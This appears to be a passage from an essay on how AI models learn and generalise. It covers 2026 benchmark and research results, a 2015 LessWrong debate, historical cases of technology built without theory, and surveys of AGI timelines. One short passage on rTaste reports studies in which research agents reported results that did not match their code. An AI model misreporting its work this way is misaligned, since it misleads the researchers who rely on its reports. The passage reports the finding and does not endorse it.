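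Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who also does well but has practised for only 100 hours. Sutskever suspected that developers made this narrow learning worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want models to do well on.

Patel suggested that pretraining might play the role of childhood or evolution. Sutskever saw similarities with both, and accepted that evolution may have prepared people for vision and movement. But he pointed out that people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for them. He took this as a sign that people simply have a better learning method.

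That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because evolution could have given people general abilities, such as planning and handling symbols, that they now use for programming. The bug example is weaker evidence, because it describes the models of 2025 and such a failure could come from poor memory of earlier attempts rather than poor generalisation.

### Learning after training ends

Sutskever also told Patel that a human is not an AGI (an artificial general intelligence) in the usual sense, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. Current language models mostly lack this ability. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before release, so using the model doesn't change them. During a task, the model can use anything in its context, the text it can currently read. Afterwards, that information is available to it only if a program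 has saved it as notes and loads them again. Developers may also train a later version on records of past use.

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a task. ARC Prize (2026) released it in March as a set of original turn-based games with no instructions, rules or goals given. A player has to discover how each game works and use that knowledge on harder levels. People can solve all the games, while the best AI systems at launch scored 0.26%.

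The score also reflects how many actions a player needs. The organisers originally compared each player with the second-best person on a level, but according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, they now use the median person. This raised scores only slightly, so it can't explain the results later in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these for the model's highest reasoning setting:

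| What the model kept between requests | Score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the notes it chose to write | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Its hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The second arrangement reached 99.9% at a lower setting. When its reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It often wrote down a game's rules in a compact code of its own and used them to plan.

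This is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly without changing its parameters. The gap between 62.7% and 98.6% also shows how much performance depends on what the system retains. But the public games have the same format as the hidden ones, so a developer could train a model to explore games of this kind, much as Sutskever described. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra an AGI and notes that the games have fixed, predictable rules, unlike most of the real world.

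The test also doesn't cover learning over months. A new employee gets better at the job over a year, and saved notes may not fully substitute for that experience. *Expenditure horizon* (July 2026) found that AI agents did better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones. This may be because people keep learning during a long project, but it could also be because agents' errors build up.

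### The record of 2026

Results from 2026 make it hard to argue that models can only repeat what they have read. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of approximate computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with the help of AI, followed in November.

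Models have improved at paid work too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude still fell short on more than half of the projects, but the gap Sutskever described between test scores and useful work had narrowed considerably.

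Jaffe and Sherburn (*TasteVal*, 2026) measured something closer to learning itself. On eight open-ended AI research problems, a model or a human expert chose experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. A researcher who needs half as much compute for experiments to reach a given score counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

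The problems in this test were fixed in advance, so it doesn't show whether models can choose good problems. *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which research agents often failed to complete experiments, reported results that didn't match their code, or misjudged whether they had enough evidence. Some of these studies may describe models weaker than the current ones.

### Breadth of ability and efficiency of learning

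These results don't conflict with the BabyLM results, because a BabyLM model starts with random parameters, while Astra and Opus start with what they learned in enormous training runs. In Solomonoff's theorem, a learner's total extra loss depends on how much weight it initially gives the true explanation. Suppose the rules of a new game take 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, but only 30 bits to describe to someone who already knows about keys, doors and mazes. If each action provides 2 bits of evidence, a learner without those concepts may need 500 actions, and one with them only 15.

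Pretraining can therefore be a very inefficient way to produce an efficient learner. When a new task resembles something in their training, the best models now appear to learn it from about as little evidence as people do, or less, but they need thousands of times more text than people to reach that point. People also have prior knowledge, so a game against adults compares two experienced learners.

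How much this matters depends on the definition of intelligence. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, defined it in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By that standard, a model that needs an extra trillion tokens to acquire the same skills is less intelligent. A company that needs a proof or a program has little reason to care how much text the model was trained on, unless the job requires knowledge that nobody has written down.

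### What reinforcement learning adds

The abilities behind the 2026 record come from reinforcement learning as well as unlabelled data. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make successful attempts at tasks more likely. Sutskever told Patel that companies now use more computing power for this than for pretraining, but his source was "what people say on Twitter," which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) fairly calls vague.

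Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model learns at each stage. A pass-or-fail grade gives at most 1 bit of information, even if the attempt took 100,000 tokens, whereas pretraining on 100,000 tokens gives the model 100,000 predictions to correct.

But a little information can make a large difference to performance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised a pretrained model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Later that year, Yang Yue and others found that pretrained models of the time could often solve the same problems as their reinforcement-trained versions, given enough attempts. For instance, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities reliable. The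 bounds from Zhu and colleagues also support this, since they needed only a very short description of what reinforcement learning had changed.

This is less clearly true of the systems of 2026, which train for longer and on more kinds of task. A pretrained model that would need a trillion attempts to find a proof can't find it in practice, so training that makes the proof reachable has added a real ability. Without comparisons between leading models before and after reinforcement learning, nobody outside the companies can say how much each stage of training contributed. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to grade attempts. A computer can check a formal proof, but judging a freelance design often takes a person, which may partly explain why models have advanced further in mathematics than in ordinary paid work.

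## What gaps in understanding say about the distance to general AI

AI systems achieved the results of 2026 while most theoretical questions about how they learn were still open. People were already arguing in about 2015 over whether such gaps in theory are evidence of how far away general AI is. In one of those arguments, on LessWrong, Jacob Cannell wrote that "we have the math figured out." Cannell and his critics made claims that we can now check.

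### The exchange of 2015

The exchange started with a complaint that general AI had been 20 years away for the past 50 years. Cannell replied that general AI would arrive around the end of Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, because hardware would then match the brain's performance. He thought general AI was impractical before that point and inevitable shortly after it.

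One objection was that the obstacle to general AI was software, which larger supercomputers couldn't fix. If a billion dollars' worth of hardware were enough, somebody would buy it just to prove the concept. Cannell answered that a machine running at human speed would take decades to educate, and that its designers would almost certainly get the first version wrong, so they would need hardware cheap enough for many attempts.

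The commenter V_V then argued that larger networks wouldn't help. V_V wrote that networks tend to overfit, so one the size of a human brain would memorise its training data and fail to generalise. A child doesn't need to see a thousand labelled apples to recognise one. V_V thought researchers would have to use unlabelled data instead, but considered this an open problem because it wasn't clear what a system trained that way should model or how to evaluate it. As evidence, V_V linked the paper by Theis and colleagues on the conflicting ways to judge a generative model.

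Cannell replied that recent progress came almost entirely from running 1980s techniques on modern graphics chips, and that the mathematics behind it was Bayesian inference. V_V found this too vague, since Bayesian inference covers dozens of algorithms with different assumptions. Someone in 1956 could equally have said that the mathematics was finished because the theory of universal computation existed. The organisers of that year's Dartmouth workshop did expect ten people to make significant advances on several basic problems of AI in two months. Cannell replied that the mathematics of learning came later, and that having it in 1956 would only have meant waiting 60 years for the hardware and software.

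Despite their argument, Cannell and V_V both thought that supervised learning worked well with enough labels, that unlabelled data was valuable, and that existing image generators were poor. Cannell added that a child who learns the word "apple" has already had years of visual experience. They also agreed that a Solomonoff learner would avoid the problem Theis and colleagues had found, though V_V pointed out that nobody can compute one.

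### How the predictions turned out

The evidence so far goes against V_V's prediction about memorisation. Networks with thousands of times more parameters than those of 2015 generalise better, not worse. Strictly speaking, the prediction is still untested, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and the models with published sizes have only passed a trillion parameters. V_V also didn't expect developers to find trillions of words of usable training data. The remark about children has held up better, since models still need thousands of times more words than a child does.

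V_V also said that no modern generative model produced realistic images or speech, and that generated text was far from passing a Turing test. This was a fair description of 2015, but V_V took it as a sign that log loss might fail on complicated data. Programs now generate images and speech that people mistake for real ones. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. V_V had noticed that turning unsupervised problems into supervised ones was starting to work for text. Next-token prediction, which does this, became the main method.

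Cannell was right that larger networks would go much further and that developers wouldn't have to wait for a new theory of inference. But "figured out" was too strong, because nobody derived the transformer, introduced in 2017, from Bayes' theorem, and nobody can yet prove that training one will find a good approximation to Bayesian inference on real text.

Cannell's timing is harder to judge because Moore's law has no agreed end date. Chip makers still shrink transistors, though more slowly than they used to. Much of the growth in computing power for AI came from companies buying far more chips and running them in parallel, which he didn't rely on. Parallel training also removed the problem of a decades-long education, since training on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days means processing more than a million tokens a second. Cannell's critic was right that some organisations would happily spend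 a billion dollars on hardware. General AI, which Cannell defines as a system that does everything a person can do, but better and at a reasonable cost, has not arrived.

V_V therefore described the state of theory more accurately but made the worse forecast. One exchange can't establish a rule, but V_V's argument was missing a step. V_V had good reason to think that nobody understood unsupervised learning, but not that this would stop people from using it.

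### Building without understanding

People who infer from gaps in understanding that general AI is far off often make the unstated assumption that nobody can build what nobody understands. Simon and colleagues mention two technologies that contradict this. Steam engines helped motivate thermodynamics, and aeroplanes helped motivate aerodynamic theory.

Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of heat engines in 1824. The theory that followed showed that an engine can turn at most a fraction

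1 − (temperature of the cold side)/(temperature of the hot side)

of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 373 kelvins and a condenser at 303, the limit is 19%. Newcomen's engine achieved about 1% or less. The theory revealed how much room there was for improvement, but mine owners didn't need it to keep their mines dry.

People can build things from good measurements even when they lack a theory. The Wright brothers had no complete theory of lift, but in 1901 they measured about 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and used the results to design their wings. AI developers use scaling laws in much the same way.

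Other technologies did need theory first. James Clerk Maxwell predicted electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, about 20 years before Heinrich Hertz produced them in a laboratory and about 30 before anyone used them for radio. The nuclear reactor is a clearer case. In a pile of uranium, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last. If k is 0.9, 1,000 neutrons shrink to about 5 after 50 generations. If k is 1.01, they grow to about 1,600 and keep growing. A pile with a k of 0.9 never produces useful power, so an inventor without a theory would have had little reason to build a larger one. Enrico Fermi's group used theory to estimate, from measurements on small piles, how large a working one had to be, and then completed it in 1942.

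The important difference is whether a partial version does anything useful. A steam engine that wastes 99% of its heat still pumps water, and its builder can compare it with a slightly different engine. Neural networks are much closer to this case. A small network takes little compute to train, and a better training method usually shows up as a lower loss or a higher test score. Trial and error would work less well for an ability that doesn't show at all until several parts are in place. People who think that missing theory puts general AI far away should be able to name such an ability. Learning on the job over months is a plausible candidate, but saved notes already provide a partial version.

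These examples can't show how often people succeed without a theory, because we mostly remember the machines that worked. Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold out of other metals by chemical means. This was impossible because chemical reactions don't change the nucleus of an atom, but without a theory of atoms, they couldn't know that. Evolution also succeeded without understanding, producing human intelligence by blind variation and selection. But it took hundreds of millions of years, so it is little help in estimating how fast engineers will progress.

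### Whether only computing power is missing

Cannell's argument leads to the opposite conclusion. If we already have the mathematics, then we lack only the computing power for general AI, and we can predict when it will arrive by tracking hardware improvements.

Faster hardware would do little to turn Solomonoff induction from an ideal into a practical method, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs an exhaustive search must try. A computer a million times faster could extend the search by only 20 bits, less than three characters of code. Neural networks avoid that search, but they lack Solomonoff's guarantee.

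A better version of the argument, without the mathematics, is that existing methods have kept improving with scale, so they may keep improving until they reach general AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to hold something like this view. In April 2026 he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026).

At least until recently, many researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, and 76% called this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes their reasons and those of the 24 researchers on AAAI's panel. They thought current systems were weak at long-term planning and causal reasoning,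 couldn't learn continuously, and lacked a human-like memory for events. More than 60% of respondents thought a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning it would work with explicit rules and symbols.

The survey doesn't indicate when general AI will arrive, because a researcher could expect a new approach next year or next century. It was also conducted in 2025 or earlier, before the systems that now find new proofs and master unfamiliar games. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in academia. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, which covers robots and other agents that act in an environment (AAAI, 2025). The chapter on that topic is more optimistic than the survey. It says researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for human-level agents, and that there is no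 apparent intrinsic obstacle so far.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng took a position between the two sides in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an undated letter that predates current systems. He expected success to come from learning algorithms that were "likely yet to be invented", but also wondered whether scaling up some existing unsupervised methods would let networks learn more complex patterns.

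It is hard to say what counts as a new method. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* defines current methods as known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas". Since the AAAI survey, developers have greatly expanded the use of reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether scaling alone was enough, depending on whether they consider this a new idea or an old idea on a larger scale.

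### Why ignorance makes arrival hard to date

Perhaps a lack of understanding only makes the arrival of general AI hard to predict, rather than making it near or far. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that breakthroughs often seem decades away until just before they happen, even to the people who make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

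Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. To know that general AI is decades off, researchers would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find. They rarely know this until they have nearly solved the problem. Experts also judge difficulty by their current tools. When Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single computer science graduate to match the whole field's work on neural networks in a week, the most common answer was five years.

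One of his examples is Ernest Rutherford, who in a 1933 speech dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Rutherford was right about the method he knew, bombarding atoms with particles, which used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of another method. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, the reaction could sustain itself. But Szilard didn't know which element would do this, and nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. Anyone who consulted physicists in 1933 could have heard both opinions and had no reliable way to choose between them.

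Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which most of the AI experts agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. Only two answered, both tentatively. One example was a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. Programs passed 90% in 2019, soon after the two years were up, so the prediction narrowly held. Experts who hesitate to say what AI won't achieve in two years have little basis for being confident about what it won't achieve in thirty.

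One criticism is that Yudkowsky's examples are all surprises. People have also called fusion power decades away for many decades and been right. Yudkowsky accepts this, and claims only that we can learn little about the true date from a forecast of "fifty years". One commenter who expected general AI to take longer replied that a lack of signs is still weak evidence that it is far off, because we might expect to see some trace of a nearly finished system.

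Another commenter compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls before every roll, including the one that shows the 1, so a forecaster who gives that estimate each time is not making a mistake. If the last necessary idea has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait likewise stays at 20 years until it arrives, but the chance that it arrives within the next five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A forecaster who knows only this rate should consider general AI within five years unlikely, but not rule it out.

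AI progress isn't quite like the die, because we can measure some of it with test scores and completed tasks. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker where such measurements exist, but it still applies to how much more progress is needed, because nobody knows which scores a general AI would have to reach.

### How much missing theory should change a forecast

Bayes' theorem shows what these arguments are really about. Suppose we start with a 40% probability that general AI will arrive within five years, and then take into account that there is no accepted theory of how it would learn. Let a be the probability of having no such theory today if general AI is near, and b the same probability if it is further away. The new probability that it is near is

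0.4a / (0.4a + 0.6b)

| No theory, if near (a) | No theory, if far (b) | Probability of arrival within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 95% | 39% |
| 60% | 95% | 30% |
| 30% | 95% | 17% |

People who agree completely about the state of the theory can still choose different values for *a*. Those who think engineers can succeed without a theory will choose a high value, and the missing theory will barely change the probability. Those who think engineers need one will choose a low value, and the missing theory will cut the probability by more than half.

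The record since 2015 supports a high value of *a*. AI systems went from generating blurry pictures to finding new mathematical proofs without an accepted theory of unsupervised learning. If progress had depended on such a theory, it should have stalled. But the missing abilities could be harder to reach by trial and error than the earlier ones. AI systems are also now good at mathematics, so if they were close to general intelligence, they might already have worked out much of the theory themselves. That would be a reason to lower *a* somewhat.

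Most people who say 40% already know that there is no accepted theory, so their estimate takes this into account. Lowering it for that reason would count the same fact twice.

A missing ability is usually better evidence about the distance to general AI than a missing theorem, because general AI must have the ability, while the theorem may only describe it. Suppose we observe that no AI system can yet learn a job over several months as a new employee does. If, for illustration, the chance of this were 50% with general AI near and 95% with it far, the observation would lower a 40% probability that general AI is near to 26%.

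### What forecasters expect, and of what

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which collected answers from 2,778 people in October 2023. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026, that includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events.

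Two founders of DeepMind have given much earlier dates. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis said in October, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can at least do the kinds of mental task that people can typically do.

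| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, same survey | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| Experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
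| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human mental abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

Legg and the 2026 experts could both be right, because a system could match a typical person at most mental tasks long before it beat top professionals in every occupation. Hassabis's standard may be higher still, since he has proposed a test that hardly any human would pass. He would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

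The expert median of 2050 is also conditional on general AI arriving before 2100. Experts gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance is about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median of 2047.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as respondents' beliefs about AI do. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet in Grace and colleagues' survey the forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but one possible reason is that respondents asked about all occupations first had to estimate dates for several individual ones, including one they expected to be among the last automated. The question's format also mattered. The forecast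 for every task was 17 years away when researchers had to name the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing them all, but 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

Recent forecasts of shorter-term progress have mostly been too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The 2026 experts expected this figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before their survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of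 AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster expected machines to be better than people at every mental task by 2030, and the group's predictions of 2025 benchmark scores had been about right. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the group as mostly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety, so they don't represent the whole field.

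These results are a reason to move the survey medians earlier but not to adopt any particular date, because someone can predict next year's benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about what it takes to do every human job. Hassabis and Legg know about unreleased systems, so their opinions deserve more weight than most, but Hassabis also runs a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress. Kanchwala sensibly points out that when several company leaders name the same number of years but define general AI differently, their agreement doesn't make the number right.

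### Which gaps bear on the distance

Gaps in understanding delay general AI only if they keep people from building it or make it too expensive to build. Many of the unsolved theoretical problems do neither.

The most important gaps leave it unclear whether a working method exists. If saved notes and occasional retraining are enough for a model to learn a job over a year, developers already have a method and only need to improve it. If not, someone has to invent one, and nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Some proofs that no method exists matter less than they seem. For example, the cryptographic limits on efficient learners don't stop a machine from matching people, who can't learn to read well-encrypted messages by looking at them either.

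Other gaps affect the cost. Nobody knows how to train a language model on as few words as a child hears, so developers pay for far more data and computing power. How much this delays general AI depends on the definition. Suppose a system can do all the required work but costs 40 times as much as a person, and its cost halves every year. It would take three years to meet the 2026 survey's limit of five times the human cost, but it would already qualify under Legg's definition, which has no cost limit. Spending more can't always make up for poor data efficiency. If a model needs 10,000 examples of a skill and only 50 exist, developers can't buy the rest.

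A third kind of ignorance makes results hard to predict. Developers can use a scaling law to forecast a model's average loss, but not whether the model will be able to run a laboratory. They can still train the model and test it, so this ignorance affects how early we know general AI is coming without directly affecting when it arrives. Similarly, proving a tighter bound on a model's error would tell us more about the model without improving it. Better predictions would affect the distance to general AI only indirectly, for example by helping developers avoid failed training runs or persuade investors to pay for larger ones.

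Finally, people may not understand a system well enough to trust it. Two networks can do equally well on every test and still behave differently in a situation that no test covered. Simon and colleagues add that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. A hospital might refuse to use a system it didn't understand, even if the system diagnosed patients better than any doctor. By Grace and colleagues' definition, this refusal would not delay general AI, because they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The 2026 survey requires a commercially available system, so regulators could delay general AI in that sense by keeping it off the market. In either case the system would already exist, and people would have to decide how to use it before they understood it.
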